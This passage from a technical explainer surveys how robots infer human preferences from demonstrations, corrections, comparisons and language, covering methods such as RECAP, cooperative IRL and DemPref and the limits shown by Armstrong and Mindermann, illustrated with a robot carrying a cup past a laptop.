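RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold or if it is a human correction, and "negative" otherwise. The policy then trains on all the data with the label as an extra input. When the robot runs, the policy receives the "positive" label and produces the kind of action that had that label in training. The cycle can then repeat with new attempts. *ExToken* (2026), a later paper on training such models, explains that RECAP can use suboptimal attempts while avoiding policy gradients, a common technique in reinforcement learning. Amin and colleagues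 say that policy gradients are difficult to apply to flow models.

Practice with RECAP more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. On an easier laundry task, two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50% without any human corrections.

The researchers also tested whether practice could remove one specific fault. They counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up, and started each attempt from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. The robot learned to position the collar correctly because people had made this part of the success criterion. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time, with no new demonstrations or takeovers.

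RECAP still needs people to label attempts and reset the scene. It also explores little, relying on randomness in the policy and human corrections to find new ways of doing a task. Other developers are working on similar methods. Le Fil Robotique's *Au-delà de l'imitation* (2026) describes Q-Planning, which combines a large cloned policy with a small network that scores actions. The small network learns from successes and failures during deployment, so the robot can improve without new demonstrations.

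### Doing without good demonstrations, or any

A robot can learn from very poor demonstrations if the reward is good enough. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2026) uses cameras to keep a simulation matched to the real workspace. When someone moves an obstacle and the old policy stops working, an operator demonstrates in virtual reality and the simulated robot resumes practising. One network copies the demonstrations while another learns from the reward, and the training targets favour whichever has the higher estimated value. With demonstrations that never reached the goal, this method succeeded in 83% to 100% of evaluation attempts, compared with 0% to 17% for two methods that pushed the practising policy to resemble the demonstrations. The robot learned to keep a safe distance from obstacles because an engineer had included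 that distance in the reward.

A reward can also come from a model trained on other tasks. Robohub's *Teaching robot policies without new demonstrations* (2025), an interview with two of ReWiND's developers, describes how the system first learns a reward function. The robot can then use this function and a pretrained policy to practise a new task that a person has only described in words.

*Cléo* (2026) uses no task-specific human demonstrations at any stage of development. An AI agent builds an environment, generates data in it, trains a policy, and repeats the process until the policy works on a real robot. The agent does its slow reasoning during development, so the robot's policy can react in real time. The tasks include precise manipulation and coordinating several arms. Without demonstrations of the task, the agent has to get the objective from its instructions, its general knowledge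 and the tests it uses to judge the policy.

### Why the laptop is still at risk

These methods suit speed and reliability, which can be measured with a clock and a success label. Almost everyone wants the cup to arrive reliably and soon. These measures don't capture the penalty for passing over the laptop, because the cup usually still arrives full and in the right place.

Suppose an engineer gives RECAP the rested person's 100 recordings, in which every cup arrives safely. At 10 steps per unit of travel, the long route takes 60 steps and the short one takes 30. Since 88 recordings follow the long route, the value function learns to predict 0.88 × 60 + 0.12 × 30 = 56.4 steps from the start. Over the whole trip, turning towards the short route has an advantage of 56.4 − 30 = 26.4, while turning towards the long one has an advantage of 56.4 − 60 = −3.6.

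With a threshold of zero, RECAP labels the 12 trips over the laptop as positive and the 88 careful ones as negative, so the robot then goes over the laptop every time. A lower threshold could label both routes positive, and the robot would then keep roughly the person's mix of routes. Maximum-entropy IRL, given the same recordings, inferred w = 5 and sent the robot around the laptop on every trip.

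Counting spills as failures can make this worse. If every unit of travel has a 1% chance of a spill, about 6% of long trips fail, compared with 3% of short ones. The success label doesn't distinguish coffee on the table from coffee in the keyboard, so the shorter route looks faster and safer. With enough runs, CUPID would also favour the demonstrations that cross the laptop. LOPAL could have a similar problem if the engineer penalised only unsteady movement. If every demonstrator wobbled while going around the laptop, LOPAL's straight-line repair might take the cup over it.

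A human takeover can add a preference to the training data that nobody had specified. If the laptop's owner is watching, they may grab the controls as soon as the cup moves towards the laptop, and RECAP will label that correction positive even though it makes the trip longer. But the owner has to be paying attention and think that intervening is worth the effort. For the rested person, going around is better by only 2 units of travel, so if taking over feels as bad as 3 units, they will let the robot cross. A hired operator whose job is to get cups delivered may have no reason to intervene at all.

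The T-shirt experiment suggests that RECAP could learn to avoid the laptop if people labelled every crossing a failure, but somebody would first have to realise that crossings matter. An agent that develops robot policies might realise this itself, since it is common knowledge that coffee damages laptops, and it could then add a penalty for crossings. But it couldn't tell from common knowledge how long a detour this owner would accept.

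## When the person is teaching and the robot can ask

Ordinary IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts with no thought of an observer, as the Pittsburgh taxi drivers did when they chose their routes. But someone who guides a cup past a laptop to train a robot knows that the robot will learn from the movement, and may act differently because of it. The robot can also ask questions, request particular demonstrations and learn from corrections.

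### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the person act. Because the players share the reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although the rules specify neither.

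With ordinary IRL, a robot that watched people in the morning and adopted their reward function would try to get coffee for itself. The game avoids this by having the robot try to get coffee for the person. It could also account for the tired person at the controls, because the reward depends on who does what. The reward can include the effort of steering when the person carries the cup and leave it out when the robot does. The robot would still have to work out how much of the person's behaviour was due to effort.

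In the paper's main example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, a robot that expects people to maximise their immediate reward concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, because one of each is as good as two of a kind only at that value. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

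Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each item followed by 50 of each is worth 51. A good teacher therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. So the best way to teach a task can differ from the best way to perform it, even when the robot's algorithm assumes the person is giving the best performance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. The robot learned from the trip using maximum-entropy IRL. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there. A teaching demonstrator chose the trajectory that maximised

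θ · φ − η‖φ_θ − φ‖²,

where φ is the trajectory's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and η sets the importance of teaching. This demonstrator visited several valuable areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot inferred the reward more accurately from the teaching demonstrations and earned more afterwards. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which few people do.

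Finding the best strategies for both players takes a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the larger games they could then solve, the person taught, the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching, and the person ended up better off.

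### How people act when they are showing

People seem to adjust their behaviour when teaching, without being told to. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models a teacher who prefers trajectories that would lead an observer to infer the right reward function. The same idea explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2.

In one of their experiments, 58 people moved through a grid towards a goal. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away two points, which gave eight possible reward functions, and everyone knew which colours were safe. One group earned a bonus for their own points. The other group was also told that a partner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their bonus.

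The first group took efficient routes. The second group visited a wider variety of safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth over them, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group. Both groups earned about the same number of points in the grid, but a standard IRL algorithm with no model of teaching inferred the reward function more accurately from the second group's demonstrations.

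Teaching is therefore another reason to keep some movements that look wasted. The pauses in Cowling's recordings conveyed nothing, but in their later work Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can carry meaning if the actor and the observer both understand that the actor intends to convey something.

Teaching can also mislead an algorithm that expects ordinary behaviour. If the rested person in the cup example exaggerates to teach the robot, they might go around the laptop 99 times in 100 instead of 88. With β = 1, the algorithm then infers a log-odds of 4.6 and therefore w = 7.6 instead of 5. The robot still correctly goes around the laptop on this table. On a table where the detour is 7 units longer than the direct route, it would also go around, although the person would rather it went over.

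### When the robot expects a teacher

A robot designed to expect teaching could correct for such exaggeration, but it will misread a person who is just doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that does not know whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, an ordinary walker is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teacher will use the grass to show that it is allowed.

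Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 1/2 chance that the grass is fine to walk on, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, that probability falls to 1/3. If it assumes the person is teaching, it falls to zero. Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary walker leaves the robot less certain than it could be, but the opposite mistake may make it certain of something false.

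Milli and Dragan proved that the second mistake is never the less costly one in any game where the person and the robot share a reward. The four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person teaches and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot expects ordinary behaviour.
3. The person behaves ordinarily and the robot expects that.
4. The person behaves ordinarily and the robot expects teaching.

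A teacher does at least as well with a robot that expects teaching as with one that expects ordinary behaviour, because the robot that expects teaching responds to a teacher in the best possible way. With a robot that expects ordinary behaviour, a teacher by definition does at least as well as an ordinary actor. An ordinary actor does at least as well with that robot as with one that expects teaching, because the robot that expects ordinary behaviour responds to it in the best possible way.

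They then tested both kinds of robot on the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues. As the proof predicted, the robot that mistook ordinary behaviour for teaching did worse than the robot that mistook teaching for ordinary behaviour. Surprisingly, the robot that expected ordinary behaviour did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, though this difference could be due to chance.

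One reason may be that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The model of ordinary behaviour fit 30% of them better than the model of teaching did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. The mix explains only part of the result, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

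Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour better did not help. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen. Suppose an ambiguous action appears three times in the data, once from a person with objective A and twice from people with objective B. A model that assigns the action the same probability under both objectives leaves the robot undecided. A model that overestimates how often people with objective B take the action predicts their behaviour less accurately overall, but it leads the robot to guess B, which is right two times out of three.

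For now, it seems safer for a robot to assume ordinary behaviour, even if people often teach. But the evidence comes from small grids with eight possible rewards, and in the cup example a robot that made this assumption overestimated w when the person taught carefully.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Demonstrations are only one way for a person to express what they want. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a common model for many kinds of feedback. In each case, the person chooses from a set of options, each corresponding to some robot behaviour. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of each choice, using the reward of the corresponding behaviour as the option's value. The table applies this model to the cup.

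| Feedback | The person's options | Corresponding behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trip they could have shown | The trip they showed |
| Comparison | The two routes the robot offers | The route they pick |
| Push on the arm | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Stop there, or finish the planned trip |
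| Instruction | Everything they might have told the robot | Any trip that fits the words |

In LOPAL, a push improves the path. Here the robot also uses the push to infer the reward, so a push away from the laptop can change how it behaves on other tables.

A robot that considers what else the person could have said can also avoid some overly literal readings. For example, a robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

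If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities. In the earlier example where w could be 1, 5 or 9, one demonstration of the long route left probabilities of 6%, 44% and 50%. Suppose the robot then shows the person two simulated routes on another table, one over the laptop and one around it that is 7 units longer, and the person picks the route over the laptop. With β = 1, the probabilities become 12%, 77% and 12%. Together, the two pieces of feedback suggest that the person cares about avoiding the laptop, but not enough to accept a 7-unit detour.

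The model depends on an accurate list of the options the person chose from. In a comparison, the robot knows both options, but for a demonstration it has to guess what else the person could have done. That guess can be badly wrong, as it was with the faulty joystick.

### Choosing a good question

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents DemPref, a method that starts with demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons, in which the person chooses between two options. A demonstration provides a lot of information but is imprecise. Each comparison provides at most one bit, but the robot can choose a question about whatever it is still unsure of. Developers also use comparisons to train language models.

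An earlier approach chose questions whose answers the robot could not predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, by this standard, no question is better than one with two identical options. The robot cannot predict the answer, but it also learns nothing. A less extreme version is asking someone whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. DemPref instead maximises

the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's average uncertainty when answering,

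which equals the information the robot expects to gain about the reward. In the cup example, after one demonstration, the question about a detour of 7 extra units is worth about 0.50 bits. A question about the original table is worth 0.21 bits, because the robot already expects the answer to be the long route. Two identical routes are worth nothing.

DemPref also has a rule for when to stop: the robot asks no more questions once none is expected to provide more information than its threshold. A question's threshold can reflect the time it takes or the number of similar questions the person has already answered. In the cup example, once the person has chosen the shorter route, another comparison of this kind should provide at most about 0.24 bits. If the engineer sets the threshold at 0.3 bits for every question, the robot stops after one question.

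Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under the Boltzmann model, asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them first, because the robot can use the demonstrations to choose better questions. In simulations and two studies with a robot arm, DemPref learned rewards more efficiently than methods that used one source of data or a different order. Jeon and colleagues found that when a simulated robot could choose what to ask for, demonstrations were best early and comparisons later.

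### A separate β for each kind of feedback

This order may not be best when demonstrations are hard to give. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, point out that someone who struggles with a joystick may have no trouble picking the better of two videos. They therefore estimate β separately for each kind of feedback. They give the person a known reward function to act on, collect some feedback, and choose the β that makes that feedback most likely.

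Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the person in the cup example, whose w is 5, makes one trip over the laptop by mistake. If the robot assumes β = 1, this trip favours w = 1 over w = 5 by about 7 to 1. If it assumes β = 3, the same trip favours w = 1 by about 400 to 1. When the demonstrator is perfect, the true reward remains one of the best-fitting rewards however low the assumed β is. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate.

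They also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when β is low, even if β is the same for both. A very unreliable demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge number of trajectories, most of which reveal little about the reward. A comparison can leave out the uninformative options. This does not contradict the theorem of Bıyık and colleagues, which is about the order of a fixed set of demonstrations and questions. But the finding means that a robot should not automatically use a person's time for demonstrations.

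In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made the controls slip so that demonstrations were difficult to give. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. Fitting β also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, but not with those who were overly optimistic, whose errors did not resemble random noise.

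Suppose the engineer does this calibration with the tired person for whom distance feels twice as bad, asking them to act as though w were 5 and each unit of travel subtracted 1 from the reward. If they still feel the extra effort, they take the long route only 27% of the time, although it is the better one under the reward they were given. The best-fitting nonnegative β is then zero, so the robot would ignore their demonstrations and ask for comparisons instead, which is much better than inferring w = 2. But the engineer would have to calibrate while the person was tired, since a β measured at the start of the shift would be 1.

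### Explaining what matters in words

A sentence can sometimes clear up an ambiguity that remains after many demonstrations. In *Masked IRL*, a language model uses the person's instruction to identify which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state matter, and training discourages the reward from depending on the others. If the instruction mentions only the laptop, the robot is less likely to learn a preference for the left side of the table. When the instruction is vague, the demonstrations help clarify it. *Show or Tell?*, an experiment with a cooperative teaching game, suggests a reason to use both. Teaching with language worsened more than teaching with demonstrations when the teacher and the learner perceived different things, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

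The robot can also explain what it still needs to learn. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot identifies the features that the demonstrations taught poorly, tells the person, and requests new demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by some of the same researchers, replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have weights near zero. It then asks about the poorly taught features and tells the person to focus on them.

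In simulations, this revised starting point improved the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories over ordinary active questioning by an average of 13% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 people, the starting point and the explanations each improved the inferred reward, and they worked best together. The researchers told participants which objectives to apply so that the answers could be checked, but this made the task easier than working out one's own preferences.

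When people are told to focus on one feature, the robot does not learn from their answers how to balance that feature against the others. In the simulations, this sometimes stalled or reversed progress. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named. In the cup example, someone asked to think only about the laptop will pick the route that stays further away from it, which does not show how long a detour they would accept.

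### Do questions help a tired person?

Answering comparisons is less physically demanding than guiding a robot's arm by hand. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, people who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while an earlier group who guided the arm rated it at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding the arm, but that difference could be due to chance, and most of it disappeared when the researchers left out physical demand. The results therefore don't clearly show that comparisons reduce mental work.

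Answering many comparisons can be exhausting. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen, such as how fast it should move and how close it should come. The full set had 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, by which time people had answered about 41. Describing their preferences aloud in their own words took people just over six minutes on average, and a language model turned the descriptions into rules for the robot. People found this less demanding than the comparisons on every measure. One participant who gave the description straight after the comparisons was so tired that their ratings noticeably changed the averages for effort and frustration.

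The comparison method in that study asked about every pair, so a robot that chose its questions well would need fewer. Better questions can also be easier to answer. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people answered six comparisons per task and found the questions less mentally demanding when they came from a method that designs both the routes and the surroundings. Simpler answers don't necessarily save effort overall, though. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that each good-or-bad rating takes little effort, but the robot needs more of them.

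The timing of the robot's questions also matters. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a household robot about their belongings. They worried less about what they had forgotten to teach it when the robot asked questions, either during the task (an average burden of 2.72) or afterwards (2.87), than when they had to lead the teaching themselves (4.67). But they felt more interrupted when the robot asked during the task (3.20) than when it waited (2.28).

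A robot can also save the teacher effort by requesting fewer, better demonstrations. In *Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2024), a learning agent requested complete demonstrations from the starting points where it was least certain. In a pilot study with 18 people, this took less of their time and felt less demanding than the alternatives. But the agent already had a reward function, so it was learning how to do the task rather than what the person wanted.

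None of these studies compared the rewards inferred from the same people when rested and when tired. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests that fatigue may have made it harder for participants to answer comparisons in the way the researchers had taught them, but the experiment was not designed to test this. In the cup example, the effect of fatigue on a person's answers probably depends on why their behaviour changed. If distance feels twice as bad only because steering is tiring, a tired person comparing two routes on a screen may choose as they would when rested. If they want the job to be over, their answers may mislead the robot as much as their demonstrations did. The simplest precaution is to ask the important questions before the shift begins.

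## Whether behaviour alone can reveal what a person wants

An algorithm that knew fatigue had made a person act as if distances were twice as long could recover the right w from that person's demonstrations. The demonstrations did not contain that fact, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour could supply it. A person's behaviour depends both on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions, and an observer sees only the combined result.

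### Every objective fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into actions. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and limits. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 is one planner, and "always take the best option" is another. A planner and a reward function fit a person with policy π if p(R) = π. To isolate the problem, the paper assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly.

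"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The ambiguity is worse when the demonstrator may be imperfect. If the demonstrator is perfect, an observer can remove most of the ambiguity about what the person wants by watching them in other environments. That doesn't help with an imperfect demonstrator, because the planner, the process that turns what the person wants into actions, could simply be a list of what they do in every environment.

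The table gives five explanations of a person who always carries the cup around the laptop.

| What the person wants | How they choose | What a robot with that objective would do |
|---|---|---|
| Short trips and a safe laptop (−1 per unit, −5 per crossing) | Take the best option | Go around |
| Nothing | Follow a fixed habit, whatever they want | Anything |
| To do exactly what they do (1 for each such action, 0 for others) | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the person |
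| Not to do what they do (−1 for each such action, 0 for others) | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | Avoid the person's action at every step |
| Long trips and crossings (+1 per unit, +5 per crossing) | Take the worst option | Go over the laptop |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three explanations degenerate because they can be built for anybody's behaviour without learning anything about the person. The last explanation is the first with both signs reversed. The long route is worth 6 and the short one 8, so someone who always picks the worse option takes the long route around the laptop. No demonstration can distinguish these five people, even though the robots that serve them behave very differently.

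A cautious robot might look for a policy that is tolerable under every reward function, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that limits this strategy. A policy's regret is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible return. According to the theorem, every policy has, under some reward function, at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

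### Whether simplicity rules out the absurd explanations

Most people would dismiss four of the five explanations as contrived. Scientists, too, usually prefer the simplest theory when many fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that choosing the simplest explanation does not let an observer work out what the person wants.

The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Given the simplest planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour, a few more lines of code apply the planner to the reward function to produce the person's policy, and a few more turn that policy into any of the three degenerate explanations. Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes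 only a few lines, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

The paper proves this much for programming languages in which these operations are short. The condition is needed because someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the right answer. The paper also sketches a proof that counting the program's running time makes no difference, although for two of the degenerate explanations the planner must be able to read the reward function's code.

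Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the right explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they describe their arguments for this as "mostly qualitative". One argument is that the right explanation has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as rational, between cultures and even with themselves after a conversation, so any particular verdict contains information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

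These arguments are weaker than the proof. The right explanation is complex, but any program that produces human behaviour has to be long, because the behaviour is itself complex. If the brain applies something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain exactly those two parts. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program and add to it. Even a slight difference can matter a great deal, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit. An explanation ten bits longer is therefore about a thousand times less likely.

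The argument against relying on simplicity may also rule out too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. One could instead propose an empty beginning and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. By the same reasoning, this explanation is nearly as simple as the best one, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

One answer is that a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any explanation that fits, but a robot will discard the planner and act on the reward function. Physicists do care how an explanation is divided when they ask what would have happened under other conditions, but they can often create those conditions and observe the result. No comparable experiment shows whether a habit is part of what a person wants or part of their planner.

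A more technical answer is that the right explanation contains more information about the person's biases than the degenerate ones do. It can be used to calculate how far each action falls short of the person's own objective, while the degenerate explanations show either no shortfall anywhere or the same shortfall everywhere. The right explanation therefore has to encode both the behaviour and a complicated table of errors, which should make it longer unless a short method can compute the errors from the behaviour. This is a fair reason to doubt that such a method exists, but it doesn't prove that none does. If the right explanation were also the shortest way to produce the behaviour, the table of errors would add no length.

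The reversed signs are harder to dismiss. Control engineers often write down costs and minimise them, where a roboticist would write down rewards and maximise them. The two programs are equally long and produce the same behaviour. Engineers know by convention that a high cost is bad, but this can't be inferred from the behaviour or the length of the program. Adding the single assumption that people tend to bring about what they want would fix the sign, but it would not resolve every other ambiguity.

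### The tired demonstrator again

Much of the ambiguity remains even if the robot considers only sensible explanations. Suppose the robot knows that β is 1 but doesn't know how much the tired person cares about the laptop or how much effort steering takes. Let each unit of travel feel like 1 + c, where 1 is the ordinary cost and c is now the extra cost from fatigue. As in the earlier calculation with a multiplier for effort, the observed 27% fits every pair of values with

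w = 3(1 + c) − 1.

A robot that plans its own trips with the ordinary distance cost will cross the laptop if c = 0, which makes w = 2, and go around it if c = 1, which makes w = 5.

Observing more behaviour can narrow down the values of c and w. Suppose the same tired person also carries cups between a sink and a shelf, where no laptop is in the way and one route is a unit longer than the other. The log-odds of taking the shorter route are 1 + c, so the person will take it 73% of the time if c is 0 and 88% of the time if c is 1. A hundred trips would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases. If the rate is 88%, then c = 1 and w = 5.

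This calculation depends on β. Someone with β = 2 and no extra effort would also take the shorter route to the shelf 88% of the time, and their trips past the laptop would imply w = 2.5. But even exact values of β, c and w don't determine what the robot should do with c.

The tired person may really want shorter trips. In that case their reward function subtracts 2 per unit of distance, their planner is the ordinary Boltzmann model, and the robot should go over the laptop. Or their reward function may still subtract 1 per unit, while fatigue makes their planner count distance twice. In that case the robot should go around it. Both explanations lead to the same predictions for every route on every table. Recording the person when rested doesn't show which is right, because what people want could also change when they are tired.

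Asking the person to compare routes on a screen would help only if steering was what made the longer route harder. If they still choose the short route because they want to go home, the robot has to treat this impatience either as a wish to respect or as a lapse to ignore, and the person's choices do not show which is correct.

### Doing better than the person

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He called this the easy version because nobody has to collect data or make an algorithm efficient, but he still considered it wide open.

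The table is already a perfect predictor, so improving its accuracy cannot help. A robot that follows it will do exactly what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better, the robot needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to throw out. Christiano concludes that the error model "isn't an afterthought". In the example of the tired demonstrator, a robot that follows a perfect predictor carries the cup over the laptop on 73% of trips. It can improve on this only by assuming that fatigue distorted the person's choices.

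The methods in earlier sections that beat their demonstrators all relied on a standard that somebody supplied and that the behaviour did not contain. T-REX used a ranking, D-REX assumed that added noise makes behaviour worse, and RECAP used success labels.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey covering economics and machine learning, describes a large example in which Google used 110 million trips to infer what travellers want from a route, including how they trade time against distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Economists have used similar methods to estimate what Danish car owners want and predict how they would respond to lower taxes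 on new cars. Christiano doubts that this approach would extend to designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences.

Even an observer who knows a person's bias exactly may be unable to infer what the person wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people who discount the future in ways that can make them change their minds. Suppose the observer knows their discounting rule and wants to work out what they would do with a consistent discount factor γ. Unless the person's discount for the first step equals γ, two reward functions can produce identical behaviour in the biased person but recommend different policies when the discount factor is γ. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, a reward one step away counts for half as much as an immediate one, so the ambiguity remains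 for any γ other than 0.5.

### Learning the planner from data

A neural network might be able to learn how a person plans, even if nobody can write down the right planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, while accepting the impossibility theorem. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption is too weak on its own, because behaviour that maximises one reward also minimises the opposite reward, so they added one of two further assumptions.

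In the first version, the algorithm receives the demonstrator's reward function for some of the tasks. It trains a network to predict the demonstrator's policy from the task and the reward function, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the demonstrator's behaviour in the remaining tasks. In the second version, the algorithm receives no reward functions and relies on the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

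The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six simulated demonstrators were a perfect planner, a short-sighted planner, two hyperbolic discounters, and two that misjudged the risk of slipping. Six more had the same traits but chose their actions with Boltzmann noise. Each method received 8,000 demonstrated policies, and in the first version 7,000 of them came with known rewards. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over each group of six.

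| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann person | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes a nearly optimal person | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was safer than assuming one model of the person. But with the perfect demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98% and the learned ones just under 90%, because a network only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. That seems right for the demonstrators without noise but too pessimistic for the noisy ones, where the exact planner lost far more because of its wrong assumption.

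Without the assumption of near-optimality, the network learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch and earned about 3% of the maximum reward. Yet it predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal and 26% for the exact planner, which earned 98% of the maximum reward. The exact planner predicted poorly partly because several actions are often equally good. The network had found a planner and rewards that together fitted the behaviour well, but the rewards were nearly worthless. Choosing between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have selected the one that earned the least reward.

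In the cup example, the first version would resemble the earlier calibration of β, in which the tired person acts on a reward function they were given. A flexible enough network could learn from a range of such tasks that the person counts distance twice, so it would not have to ignore their demonstrations. But the network would attribute the doubling to the planner because the engineer had declared the true costs in advance. The data would fit equally well if the person had been told one objective but was pursuing another.

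These tests used simulated people on small grids, so they show that the approach can work when its assumptions hold, but not that real people have the same biases across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

### Modelling limited planning

Another option is to choose a planner that resembles human thinking more closely than the Boltzmann model does. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who cannot plan everything in advance. The simulated person looks ahead through a random number of situations, follows the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

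In one test, someone has to collect a gem from a maze in which each key opens one door. They use their only key on the door nearest the blue gem, without realising that they needed two other keys first, and get stuck. The algorithm still infers that they wanted the blue gem, because a person who looked only a few steps ahead would make this mistake.

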